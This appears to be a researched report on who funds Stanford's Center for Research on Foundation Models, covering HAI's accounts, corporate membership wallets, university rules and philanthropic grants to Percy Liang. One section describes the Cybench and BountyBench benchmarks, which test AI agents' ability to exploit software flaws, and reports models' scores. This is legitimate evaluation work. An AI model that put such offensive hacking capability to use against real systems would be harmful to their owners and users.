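# Who pays for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and what that means for its independence

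## CRFM's place in Stanford HAI, its governance and the institute's accounts

The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) at Stanford University studies, builds and tests large AI models. Stanford opened it in August 2021 inside the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Percy Liang, a computer scientist, directs the center. It is best known for its public tests and scorecards, which cover models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. Some of the companies whose models it tests also support AI research at Stanford with money, computing power or free use of their models. Foundations and individual donors support this research too.

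That support can come through HAI, which raises funds for the whole institute, through CRFM itself, or through the research group that Liang runs in addition to directing CRFM. A company's payment to HAI or a grant for Liang's research therefore does not necessarily fund CRFM.

### What CRFM does and what it needs

CRFM coined the term "foundation model" for an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Stanford HAI's *2020–2021 Annual Report* (2022) traces the center to a meeting in October 2020, where researchers from OpenAI, HAI and other universities discussed GPT-3, then the largest publicly disclosed language model of its type. OpenAI staff therefore took part in the discussions that led to CRFM, which now grades OpenAI, though HAI's account of the meeting mentions no payment.

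Liang first planned to build a copy of GPT-3. In Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* (2022), he explained that this plan soon widened into a mission to "evaluate and benchmark and document what's happening" with such models. He compared a good benchmark to a product's nutrition label. He left open whether CRFM might one day become an independent auditor of AI systems.

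CRFM does most of its testing through two projects. Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) puts many models through the same tests under the same conditions and publishes the results. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. CRFM launched the index in October 2023 and found what Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2024* calls an alarming lack of transparency. The index's 2024 edition found considerable improvement, with companies publishing new transparency reports through the index. More recently, CRFM started Marin, an open lab for building foundation models. Marin now appears on the HELM leaderboards and in the FMTI, so CRFM also grades its own work, which is a conflict of interest that does not come from outside funders.

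Testing on this scale is expensive. Stanford HAI reported that in 2024–25 CRFM evaluated 48 vision-language models on 35 datasets, 17 audio models on 20 datasets and 78 language models on five safety datasets. If every model was tested on every dataset in its group, that makes about 2,400 model-dataset pairs, each with many questions. Engineers have to write and maintain software that runs the same test on models built in different ways. To run models with public weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the center also needs hardware, which it must own, rent or receive from someone.

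Closed models are more awkward to test because they run only on their developer's machines, and outsiders reach them through a programming interface, usually for a fee. A tester must either pay the company under test or accept free access from it. Training models costs even more. Stanford HAI complained in its announcement of the center, *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021), that industry held most of the engineering skill and computing power that training requires. CRFM's purpose was to open this work to more people, so it had to find those same scarce resources for a university.

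### Who is in charge

The university has authority over HAI's director, who has authority over Liang. James Landay, a computer scientist who studies how people use technology, leads HAI as its Denning Director, and Stanford HAI's *About* page lists Russell Wald as executive director. Stanford HAI said in 2024 that Wald's duties cover research and industry programs, so the same manager oversees the institute's research activities and its dealings with corporate members.

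Liang directs CRFM and is a senior fellow of HAI. In the same 2024 report, HAI listed an executive director and an advisory group for another of its centers, the Digital Economy Lab, but listed neither for CRFM. It also did not explain who appoints CRFM's director or approves the center's spending. Liang said in 2022 that a mission of CRFM's scale should not belong to Stanford alone and that its governance should be much more decentralized, but the center has stayed inside HAI.

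Fei-Fei Li, John Etchemendy, Christopher Manning and Landay founded HAI in 2019. Li and Etchemendy were its first co-directors, and Landay joined them in 2023–24. During 2024–25 HAI absorbed the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a much older body that it had previously listed as a research partner. The move brought three new corporate members into HAI's industry programs.

On May 4, 2026, the university announced a larger change, the merger of HAI with Stanford Data Science, the university's other flagship organization in the field. The university kept the HAI name and confirmed Landay as sole head, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026). Li became special advisor on AI to Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, and co-chair of HAI's advisory council. Etchemendy stayed on as a senior fellow and advisor. Emmanuel Candès,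 who had launched and led Stanford Data Science, became an associate director responsible for computing resources.

CRFM appears to remain part of HAI. Stanford CRFM's *About Us* page placed the center at HAI in April 2026, and the merger announcement lists a center studying foundation models among those HAI runs, without naming it. The merger may affect CRFM through Marlowe, the high-performance computing cluster that Stanford Data Science brings with it. Time on Marlowe could reduce CRFM's need for donated computing when it trains models or tests open ones. It would not help CRFM test closed models, which the center can access only through their developers. HAI has not announced a share of the cluster for CRFM.

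Outsiders, including donors and technology executives, have a formal place in the institute through its advisory council. HAI's annual reports describe the council's members as leaders in science, civil society and business who give expert advice on the institute's mission and programs. John Hennessy, a former Stanford president and Li's fellow co-chair, says in Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026) that the council also helps to "identify and secure the resources" that HAI needs. None of these descriptions gives the council a vote on budgets, appointments or research results, but they don't exclude it from any matter either. The case that it has no control over research therefore rests on the word "advice" rather than on a published rule.

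Several people on the council have had an interest in how AI companies fare. Hennessy became chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2018. Li founded an AI company, World Labs. Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* listed James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google and Alphabet, as a council member in April 2026. Reid Hoffman, a major donor to HAI, chaired the council for years before Li and Hennessy took over. The 2020 membership list, which Stanford HAI printed without employers, included Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Ram Shriram, whose name is on two of HAI's faculty fellowships. Stanford HAI also reported that its deputy director, Michael Sellitto, left in June 2022 for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. These ties are to HAI, which describes none of these people as having a part in CRFM's testing. They matter mainly because HAI controls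 the setting in which CRFM works.

HAI has one formal check on the research it funds, the Ethics and Society Review. Applicants for HAI grants must consider what harm their projects might do and how to reduce it, and a faculty panel works with them where needed before HAI releases the money. As HAI describes it, the review covers the consequences of research and does not cover conflicts of interest with funders.

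### Kinds of support

Universities sort outside support by what the funder can expect in return, and the labels matter for reading HAI's accounts.

- A **gift** is money given without a contracted piece of research in return. The donor may still restrict its purpose, for instance to one center or one grant program.
- **Sponsored research** comes under an agreement that sets out the work and the researchers' obligations to the funder.
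- **In-kind support** is help in goods or services. For CRFM this mostly means computing power and free use of models.
- **Corporate membership** is a yearly fee that gives a company access to HAI's faculty, students, events and research projects. At the top level, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Founding Members Program*, the fee is $5 million a year, and the member can direct $1,155,000 of that to research and activities it chooses.

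A sponsored project has a contract whose terms someone could in principle inspect. A gift carries fewer written obligations, but a donor who dislikes the results can decline to give again. Membership is somewhere between the two, because the company has a say over topics but doesn't commission a particular finding.

HAI's accounts also list endowment payouts, the yearly income from donations that the university has invested. This income is the least likely to be cut if a current funder is displeased, because the donors have already given the money.

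### The accounts

HAI publishes a short summary of its finances each year. The table covers 2020–21, when CRFM took shape, through 2024–25, the last full year before the merger. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and percentages are shares of total income.

| Fiscal year | Total income | Gifts and other income | Endowment payouts | Sponsored research | In-kind cloud credits | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
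| FY21 | 29.7 | 24.7 (83%) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 19.8 |
| FY22 | 64.9 | 56.8 (88%) | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 29.3 |
| FY23 | 77.0 | 64.9 (84%) | 9.0 | 3.0 | no line | 20.8 |
| FY24 | 39.1 | 31.9 (82%) | 4.5 | 2.7 | no line | 30.7 |
| FY25 | 36.2 | 30.3 (83.5%) | 4.6 | 1.4 | no line | 34.5 |

The FY22 spending figure is the sum of the individual line items because Stanford HAI's printed total, $27.3 million, omits $2 million for a facilities upgrade.

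HAI's income more than doubled in FY22, peaked in FY23 and then fell by about half. Across those two years HAI took in about $142 million and spent about $50 million. The accounts do not explain the gap. A plausible explanation is that HAI records large multi-year gifts as income when they arrive. The surplus is not simply money that donors gave for investment, because HAI excludes additions to endowment principal from its income. By FY25 the yearly surplus had shrunk to less than $2 million. If HAI has no large reserve from the earlier years, it has more reason to worry about each renewal now than it did in 2023.

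In every year, "gifts and other income" makes up more than four fifths of the total, and HAI does not divide it by type of payer. Stanford HAI's *Support HAI* page credits individuals, foundations and corporations together. Readers of the accounts cannot distinguish any corporate payments in this category from individual donations, so the small share for sponsored research, about 4% in most years, is not evidence that companies contribute little.

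Stanford HAI's accounts do not list membership fees separately. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2024) names Accenture, Google, IBM, McKinsey, PepsiCo, SCBx and Wells Fargo among the institute's industry funders, but the financial page does not show where their payments were recorded. One founding membership at the current price exceeds HAI's total sponsored research income in any of the five years, so fees at that level cannot all have been recorded as sponsored research. For 2024–25, HAI also reported securing $22 million for research projects and collaborations through its industry programs, while sponsored research brought in $1.4 million. Most of the companies' money that HAI received that year must therefore have been recorded under "gifts and other income", unless the university recorded it outside HAI's accounts.

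If HAI received and recorded all $22 million in FY25, companies supplied nearly three quarters of that line and about 60% of HAI's total income. This is an upper estimate, since "secured" could include promises covering several years. It still suggests that corporate money is a much larger part of HAI's budget than most readers would assume from a heading that begins with "gifts".

Cloud credits, which are prepaid time on a company's computers, are harder to trace after FY22, the last year HAI counted them as income ($3.2 million, or 5% of the total). HAI continued to give researchers credits supplied by Google and Microsoft, including $2 million worth in FY23. It either moved their value into "other income" or stopped counting them, but the accounts don't show which. A fall in reported income between FY22 and a later year may therefore partly reflect a change in bookkeeping.

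None of these accounts lists CRFM's income or spending separately. In FY22, HAI described its operations spending as covering the institute itself, the Digital Economy Lab and the Center for the Study of Language and Information, but did not mention CRFM. The center's costs may have been part of HAI's research spending that year, or Liang may have paid many of them from grants that never passed through HAI. Donors can also direct a gift to a particular HAI center, but the accounts do not show how much anyone has directed to CRFM. HAI's 2024 report lists a set of tests for financial uses that was added to HELM among the projects its industry collaborations supported, but gives no amount.

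CRFM has no published budget and no reliable staff count. HAI's figures for the center's first year range from more than 120 faculty and students to more than 200 people, and the figure in the launch announcement was more than 175 researchers. These figures include everyone who took part, most of whom had posts elsewhere in the university. The 2024 annual report lists only nine CRFM researchers: Liang, three research engineers and five students, one of whom also led the center's work on society. Nine may be closer to the size of the group that did the daily work, but HAI does not present the list as a payroll, and the list does not show who paid their salaries.

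## What companies pay to join Stanford HAI and what they receive

Stanford CRFM's *Support our research on foundation models*, an undated page for prospective donors, directs corporations to HAI's membership program. The page lists Google as a supporter and separately thanks it for computing power. Google therefore seems to have given the center something besides computing, but the page doesn't state the amount or whether the support came through Google's HAI membership.

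### Fees and wallets

Companies at the top level, which Stanford HAI calls founding members, commit to paying the $5 million yearly fee for three years, or $15 million in all. Each founding member can direct $3.465 million of that total, or 23%, and HAI calls this part the member's "wallet".

Companies can pay less by joining as affiliates. In 2022, an affiliate paid $1 million a year and had a wallet of $400,000, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Corporate Affiliate Program*. Stanford HAI's *HAI Industrial Affiliates Program* (2025) lists the same fee but a larger wallet of $550,000. HAI now calls this level the Strategic Tier and offers two cheaper ones, Impact and Ecosystem. The table compares these terms with those of the Stanford AI Lab, which runs its own affiliate program. The current prices come from Stanford HAI's *Industry* page as of November 2026. That page has a heading for founding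 members but no price, so the founding terms come from the program's brochure.

| Membership | Yearly fee | Yearly wallet | Share the member directs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAI founding member | $5,000,000 | $1,155,000 | 23% |
| HAI affiliate, 2022 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | 40% |
| HAI affiliate, 2025 (now Strategic) | $1,000,000 | $550,000 | 55% |
| HAI Impact | $350,000 | $200,000 | 57% |
| HAI Ecosystem | $75,000 | none | 0% |
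| Stanford AI Lab affiliate | $250,000 | none | 0% |

A founding member pays five times as much as a Strategic member for a wallet only about twice as large. Each founding member's fee therefore leaves HAI $3.845 million a year to spend as it likes, compared with $450,000 from a Strategic member. Founding fees are also more secure, since a founding member commits for three years and an affiliate in 2025 had to commit for only one. But losing a founding member would affect HAI's finances more, because one founding fee equals about 14% of the institute's total income in 2024–25.

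The Stanford AI Lab, which HAI absorbed that year, does not offer its affiliates a wallet. Its *Affiliates* page describes the $250,000 fee as unrestricted support for faculty, students and the program itself. A member can add $85,000 and ask the lab to spend it on a particular research area or professor, but the program's director decides.

HAI's prices are high even by Stanford's standards. *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* (The Stanford Daily, 2019) reported that 68 departments participated, with yearly fees from $15,000 to $500,000. HAI's founding fee is ten times the highest of those fees.

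### What the money buys

In 2022, members could use their wallets to buy "research tokens" from Stanford HAI at $85,000 each and spend them on projects across Stanford that matched their "priorities and corporate agendas". A $400,000 wallet covered four tokens. Members can also use their wallets to pay for a PhD student to work with a company mentor under a Stanford professor, or to send one of their own researchers to campus as a visiting scholar. Some of the money can go to recruiting students and raising the company's profile on campus.

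Membership also brings invitations to conferences, seminars and executive breakfasts, and the chance to nominate speakers. Some members have also received training. In 2023–24 HAI ran a three-day course on responsible AI for 65 executives from Accenture, a consulting firm. The following year it taught Accenture's clients in Abu Dhabi and Singapore, and those in Abu Dhabi earned a joint Stanford-Accenture certificate. HAI's reports don't make clear whether the membership fee covered these courses.

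Research projects follow a yearly cycle, which Stanford HAI sets out for new members:

1. The company clarifies its AI priorities for the year, and "technical matchmaking" with faculty begins.
2. The two sides agree on measures of success, the scope of the projects and concrete proposals from faculty.
3. They settle how often they will communicate about each project, and by what means.
4. The projects start, with check-ins during the year.
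5. Researchers present their results, and the two sides discuss whether to renew the projects or reassess.

The company has the most influence when it helps decide which projects get money and, a year later, which ones continue. None of the steps gives it a right to approve or change a finding, but a professor who wants a second year of funding has a reason to keep the company interested.

### The members and their links to CRFM

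Google says it is a founding member, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, praised the Founding Members Program in HAI's brochures. IBM and Wells Fargo were probably founding members too, because Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2022) quotes both as corporate members in 2021–22, before the affiliate program had any members. Accenture became the first in December 2022, according to AIwire's *Accenture Becomes Inaugural Member of Corporate Affiliate Program at Stanford HAI* (2022), which was based on a company release. The software company SAP joined in October 2023. By 2025, HAI's affiliate brochure also quoted PepsiCo, the Thai financial group SCBX, the luxury goods company LVMH and the consultancy McKinsey. In 2024–25, HAI started another affiliate program, on efficient and self-improving AI systems, with IBM and the venture capital firm Felicis as members.

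In April 2026 the Stanford AI Lab listed UST Global, Google, Evernorth, Accenture, McKinsey and OtterAI as members. By August it listed only UST Global and Evernorth. The other four may have left, or may have moved into HAI's own program after the lab became part of the institute.

Most of HAI's known members mainly buy AI or advise others on using it. These companies have some reason to want strict tests, because a flattering score could lead them to choose a poor product. But Google and IBM develop foundation models, so they have a direct interest in how a center like CRFM grades their models.

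There are few recorded links between members and CRFM. In 2021–22, with help from HAI's industry staff, CRFM presented its work at events with Google, IBM and Wells Fargo. That same year, the founding members program paid for projects on foundation models, AI trust, conversational AI and other subjects. Stanford HAI does not name the recipients, and they may not have been at CRFM, since many other Stanford researchers study foundation models. When SAP joined, Stanford HAI (2023) announced that the company would support new research on foundation models and generative AI. Walter Sun, SAP's head of AI, said he looked forward to engaging with CRFM, but the announcement mentions no sum or project for CRFM.

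HAI's 2022 and 2025 brochures also list foundation models, CRFM's subject, as a focus area for members, with Percy Liang's name beside it. A member could therefore ask to fund work in Liang's field, though the brochures don't show that any member did.

The tests for financial uses that industry collaborations helped add to HELM are more telling, because companies' support changed what CRFM's main project measures. HAI has not said which companies were involved. Such tests would help banks and anyone else who wants to know whether a language model can handle financial questions.

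For 2024–25, Stanford HAI names four papers and projects that its affiliates supported. They cover a method for trading stocks, AI governance in decentralized organizations, software in which people and AI agents work together, and the simulation of human behavior with language models. Liang co-authored the last, *Generative Agents*, but none of the four is part of HELM or the FMTI.

### How much money this adds up to

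In 2021–22, according to Stanford HAI, the founding members program distributed almost $1.5 million to faculty and programs across the university, compared with the $11.1 million that HAI awarded through its own grant programs. On the current terms, three founding members would have had about $3.5 million in their wallets to direct in a year. Perhaps wallets were smaller then, or members saved part of the money for later.

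The second total, the $22 million that Stanford HAI secured through its industry programs in 2024–25, is much larger. HAI did not state how many years of payments it covers. If it were one year of membership fees alone, it would equal 22 Strategic memberships, or four founding and two Strategic ones. A multi-year total seems more likely, because HAI wrote that it had concentrated on long-term memberships that year, and one new three-year founding agreement would account for $15 million. The total may also include money other than membership fees, since the same passage mentions "targeted gifts".

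In that year HAI's industry affiliate program also paid for more than 50 new projects, which benefited over 40 faculty members. If each cost $85,000, the price of one research token, 50 projects would come to about $4.3 million. This estimate is rough because HAI does not publish what individual projects received, but it suggests that much of the $22 million was for other things or later years.

### What the rules forbid

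In October 2019, six months after HAI's launch, its co-director John Etchemendy published Stanford HAI's statement *On Independence and Influence* (2019). "No outside entities set our research agenda or determine its outcome or dissemination," he wrote. He said HAI would listen to donors' advice but make its own decisions about hiring, policy recommendations and events. To avoid depending on any one source, it would seek money from federal research funds, foundations, individuals, corporate philanthropy and corporate research grants. Etchemendy added that HAI had published a more detailed fundraising policy, but the statement doesn't give that policy's terms or limit how much HAI may take from one company or from industry as a whole.

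Stanford sets more specific rules for all its affiliate programs in *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (1982, last revised February 2019). Companies may suggest research, but faculty choose the topics and participants and direct the work. Members get no special rights to intellectual property. Researchers must make all results available to members and the public alike, "in an open and timely manner". Each program must publish its members' names and its prices. It must also apply for renewal every year and identify in the application any participating faculty who have other ties to a member, such as consulting work or stock.

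These rules protect CRFM. A member that disliked a HELM result from an affiliate project could not lawfully keep it secret under the membership or claim to own it. Stanford also bars visiting scholars in affiliate programs from pursuing projects with a defined scope of work or deliverables for their employer. A company that wants more control has to sign a sponsored research agreement.

HAI's wallet is harder to reconcile with the same rules. Under the policy, membership fees are unrestricted income that the managing faculty spend at their discretion. A company can ask for money to go to a certain area or a named professor only if it gives that money on top of the fee, and the program's director still decides. The AI Lab's terms closely match this, but HAI's wallet comes out of the fee itself, and HAI tells members they can choose how to use it. The policy also defines affiliate programs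 as involving "no budget or specific work plan", while HAI agrees on project scopes and measures of success with each new member.

The wallet may be compatible with the university's policies in practice. Faculty write the proposals, nobody has to accept a company's project, and HAI could treat a member's choice as a request that its director can refuse. HAI says its affiliate program is subject to the university's policies, but its brochures do not explain how the wallet fits within them.

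Stanford HAI's current page also offers Strategic members "early visibility into results", which raises a smaller problem. Early access does not give members control over a result, and the public may still see it soon afterward, so for most research it hardly matters. But when a test ranks companies' models, even a few weeks' notice could help a company prepare its response or fix a weakness before its competitors learn of their own. HAI has not reported giving any member an early look at CRFM's scores.

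### Who chooses the questions

Sponsors can influence research without changing any results, by choosing which projects to fund. Professors have limited time and need money for students and engineers, so the proposals that companies pay for are more likely to be carried out. Over several years, the university will know more about the questions that companies wanted answered and less about the rest, even if each project is honest and well done and the researchers publish everything they find.

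John Ioannidis, who co-directs a Stanford center that studies how research is done, told The Stanford Daily in 2019 that such funding can "distort research agendas, even subconsciously". He cited a 2010 paper in which the German doctor Wolfgang Becker-Brüser wrote that company-sponsored studies are three times as likely to reach conclusions that favor industry. That finding is a reason for caution, but it is about conclusions rather than the choice of questions, and it does not come from AI research. Ioannidis opposed a ban on affiliate programs and thought industry and universities could do good work together under clear and transparent rules.

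Fei-Fei Li, then HAI's co-director, had warned at a public event shortly before that the line between academic and industry-sponsored research had "blurred a lot", and called for a consistent framework to govern corporate money. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, argued that outsiders should be able to examine the conditions attached to any program. HAI meets part of that standard by publishing most of its prices and the size of its wallets, but it doesn't publish what each member chose to fund.

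Companies in some other Stanford programs have had more formal power. In 2019, members paying $250,000 a year to the university's Natural Gas Initiative got a permanent seat on a board that helped set research priorities. HAI's published terms include no such seat. But on its current page, HAI tells prospective Strategic members that they "help shape the problems" its researchers study, such as how businesses adopt AI and how to make AI agents safe. This is hard to reconcile with Etchemendy's claim that no outsider sets HAI's agenda, unless "set" means having the final say.

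The worry about agendas has reasonable answers. Foundations and governments have preferences too, so a professor with no corporate money still has to please a funder. Companies also know about practical problems that academics may miss. And HAI can spend the part of the fees outside the wallet on subjects that no member would pay for. This last answer is a good one if HAI does this, but outsiders can't check because its accounts don't separate membership money from other gifts. To measure members' effect on research agendas directly, a researcher would need a list of the proposals they turned down as well as those they funded.

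The choice of questions matters more for CRFM than for most research centers, because a weakness that nobody tests for stays out of the rankings. For example, a company with a poor record on privacy wouldn't need to change its privacy score if CRFM never found the money to produce one. This is a practical concern because the center's staff is small, and when its few engineers work on a test that a sponsor wants, they have less time for other tests.

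## Philanthropic grants to CRFM and to its director's research

Philanthropic grants can pay for tests that no company wants to sponsor. Some donors to CRFM and Liang's research publish the amount and purpose of each grant, so their money is easier to trace than HAI's membership fees. But these donors also favor certain subjects, and several have had close ties to AI companies.

### Open Philanthropy's five grants

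Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has made five known grants for work led by Percy Liang, totaling about $6.05 million. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures.

| Awarded | Amount | Term | Purpose | Link to CRFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | $25,000 | not stated | Time for Liang to prepare a larger proposal | Before CRFM |
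| May 2017 | $1,337,600 | 4 years | AI safety and alignment research | Before CRFM |
| November 2021 | $1,500,000 | 3 years | AI safety and alignment research | Liang's research, center not named |
| April 2023 | $250,000 | not stated | An additional engineer for HELM | CRFM project |
| July 2024 | $2,937,000 | not stated | A benchmark of AI agents' cyber capabilities | Led by Liang, center not named |

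The small first grant paid for the time Liang needed to apply for the second, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*. The two grants totaled $1.36 million, and Stanford received them four years before CRFM existed. Open Philanthropy made the next grant three months after the center opened, to support Liang's research on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and to train younger researchers.

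Only the April 2023 grant was explicitly for a CRFM project. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Language Model Evaluations* describes the grant's purpose as testing the capabilities, safety and fairness of language models. The grant was 4% of the total, but it paid for an engineer at a center that had few of them.

The May 2017 grant is the best documented, because the donor published its doubts along with the amount. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, the money would support Liang and about three graduate students, at $320,000 to $350,000 a year. Liang planned to spend about a fifth of his research time on the work. He proposed topics such as protecting machine learning systems from deliberate attacks and building models that can detect when their predictions are uncertain. Two technical advisors liked the proposal overall but disagreed with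 Liang, and with each other, about the value of some parts.

Despite these disagreements, Open Philanthropy left Liang's research agenda open because it expected to learn more by discussing the options with him over time. Its program officer, Daniel Dewey, had already changed his mind once about a line of research after Liang argued for it.

The donor still had some influence. It planned a detailed check-in every six months and, if both sides had time, an informal talk about once a month. At the end of the grant, its advisors would judge the results and Liang's next steps, and it would then decide whether to renew. It thought the most likely reason to stop would be that Liang decided alignment research wasn't a good fit for him or his students. Liang could therefore choose his own problems, provided he stayed in the field the donor wanted to build.

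The July 2024 grant gave the donor more say over the subject. Open Philanthropy awarded it through a call for proposals to test AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) on "consequential real-world tasks", according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. New York University received $2,077,350 under the same call for a second cyber benchmark, according to Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. In June 2025 the donor gave the University of California, Berkeley $3,390,000 for a third, under a later call described in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*. The three grants total $8.4 million. The donor clearly wanted such tests to exist, though Liang may well have wanted to build one anyway.

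The $6.05 million excludes one related grant because Liang did not lead the work. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark* describes an $880,000 grant for Tatsunori Hashimoto, a Stanford computer scientist who has worked with Liang on a CRFM project. Hashimoto's study tests how well AI agents come up with ideas for machine learning research.

### What the cyber grant produced

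The grant's most likely products are two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy but does not identify the grant. It was published in August 2024, only a month after the award, so most of the work must predate the award. Liang's three-year grant from 2021 may have covered some of it.

Cybench consists of 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which security professionals look for a weakness in a computer system and exploit it to retrieve a secret string of text. An AI agent gets a description of the task and some files. It types a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, until it submits an answer or reaches its limit. It gets one point only if it submits the right string. The researchers also split the tasks into smaller questions to measure partial progress. They rated each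 task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most whole tasks, with seven (17.5%). Without the smaller questions as a guide, no model solved a task that had taken the first human team longer than 11 minutes.

*BountyBench* (2025) came out ten months after the July 2024 grant, and its acknowledgments also credit Open Philanthropy, so that grant is a more plausible source of its funding. It uses 25 real software systems and 40 flaws for which people had earned rewards. Agents had to find, exploit or repair a flaw. The best results were 90% for repairs and 67.5% for exploits, but no agent found more than 12.5% of the flaws without being told what to look for.

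Good Ventures says the grant was for measuring "cyberoffense", but about a third of BountyBench is defensive. If the grant did pay for BountyBench, the researchers were free to go beyond what the donor asked for.

Liang also co-wrote a later study in the same field, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), which had different funders. An HAI seed grant and an unrestricted gift from OpenAI, whose models CRFM tests, supported it. The acknowledgments do not show how large the gift was or which of the researchers received it. Open Philanthropy's support for this kind of research therefore did not keep it free of company money.

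### Schmidt Futures and the McGovern Foundation

Stanford CRFM names two philanthropic organizations among its supporters, Schmidt Futures and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, without giving amounts.

Schmidt Futures is the philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife, Wendy. In 2022 it started AI2050, a grant program for individual researchers, and the Schmidts committed $125 million to it over five years. Liang was one of the first five fellows that Schmidt Futures announced, as was Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs HAI's Digital Economy Lab.

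This money went to Liang by name, but it supported CRFM's main projects. AI2050's *Percy Liang* lists both HELM and the first Foundation Model Transparency Index among the results of his fellowship. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) also credits an AI2050 grant. Neither source gives the amount. As a rough guide, the next year's senior fellows received $7 million in total for two-year projects, according to Benjamin Peltz's *Anima Anandkumar and Fei-Fei Li Named AI2050 Senior Fellows by Schmidt Futures*. Li, one of those fellows, was co-director of HAI at the time.

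The Schmidts founded a second organization, Schmidt Sciences, in 2024. Schmidt Sciences' *Percy Liang* connects Liang with AI2050 and with a newer program, AI Safety Science, but gives no amount for either. AI Safety Science began with $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). It also offers researchers access to OpenAI's models, so philanthropic support can come with help from a company whose models the researchers may be testing.

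Less is known about the McGovern Foundation's support. A conflict-of-interest note in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), CRFM's founding report, lists the foundation, Google and Microsoft as funders of the center as of July 2022. According to the note, their money was not directly related to the report, but the listing shows that the foundation funded CRFM itself rather than only HAI or Liang.

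### The Hoffman-Yee grant

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Michelle Yee pay for HAI's largest research awards. In August 2022, a team led by Liang won one for work on foundation models. Stanford HAI called this award a grant to CRFM. Liang's team was one of six that shared $2.75 million, and each team could receive up to $2 million more over the next two years (Stanford HAI, 2022). HAI's annual report incorrectly says that the six teams were "each awarded a total of $2.75 million".

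Later figures are consistent with the earlier announcement. If each team had received $2.75 million, that round alone would have cost $16.5 million, nearly all of the $17.75 million in Hoffman-Yee grants that HAI had awarded from the start of the program to November 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Four Research Teams Awarded New Hoffman-Yee Grant Funding* (2023). The 2023 announcement also put the initial grants at $500,000 per team and named Liang's team as one of four that would receive up to $2 million more.

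CRFM's team could therefore have received up to about $2.5 million. Liang had 13 co-investigators, including Fei-Fei Li and Hashimoto, and their plans also covered robotics, law and medicine. An equal split would have given each professor less than $180,000. Some of the money reached CRFM's scorecards, since the first transparency index credits the Hoffman-Yee program as well as AI2050.

According to HAI, Hoffman and Yee did not choose the winners. Stanford faculty reviewed more than 20 proposals in two rounds, and the proposals also went through an ethics review. This makes the grant more independent of its donors than one awarded by a foundation's own staff. But HAI had its own conflict of interest, because Li was both its co-director and a member of a winning team.

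Liang has also received government and corporate money. His profile on AI2050's site lists a 2016 CAREER award, which the US National Science Foundation gives to professors early in their careers, and a 2014 faculty fellowship from Microsoft's research division. Both came years before CRFM existed and before Liang began grading technology companies.

### Donors' ties to AI companies

Hoffman had the most direct ties. He had been at the venture capital firm Greylock Partners since 2009, and Stanford HAI (2021) described him as chair of its advisory council. When Liang's team won its grant in August 2022, Hoffman also sat on the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft. He said in 2021 that he supported HAI because companies were adopting AI quickly and universities could do complementary work for the public good. This is a sensible reason to fund a center like CRFM, though Hoffman had interests in both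 AI companies and HAI.

Schmidt no longer ran Google when he started AI2050, but his co-chair, James Manyika, had just become Google's head of technology and society, according to NBC San Diego. Manyika later appeared on HAI's advisory council. Schmidt and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic, whose models CRFM tests, in 2021. Moskovitz is one of Open Philanthropy's main funders, and its last three grants to Liang came after his investment.

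The McGovern Foundation's known tie to AI companies is weaker. It and Schmidt Sciences contributed to an AI safety research fund alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Contributing to the same fund as a company does not give a foundation a stake in that company's success.

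The transparency index did not favor the companies these donors had ties to. Its first edition, which Hoffman's and Schmidt's programs helped fund, found the alarming lack of transparency that HAI later described. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Google 41 points out of 100 and OpenAI 35, against an average of about 41.

Cybench's results are harder to interpret in this way. Anthropic's model came first on whole tasks, and OpenAI's led on two other measures. A high hacking score suggests that a model is both capable and potentially dangerous, so an investor in either company could have reasons to want a higher score or a lower one.

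### The dispute over donors' influence

Critics of safety-minded donors worry more about which subjects researchers study than about particular scores. They argue that when a few rich people fund research on catastrophic risks, universities and governments pay less attention to harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. Donors could have this effect even if they sincerely want to protect the public.

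Cybench shows how grant-funded research can reach policymakers. Zhang and colleagues wrote that governments needed more evidence to regulate AI responsibly, and offered their benchmark as a source of that evidence. According to *BountyBench*, by May 2025 it had informed safety work by Anthropic and the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. Officials can more easily act on a risk that someone has measured, so a donor who funds the measurement affects what officials discuss.

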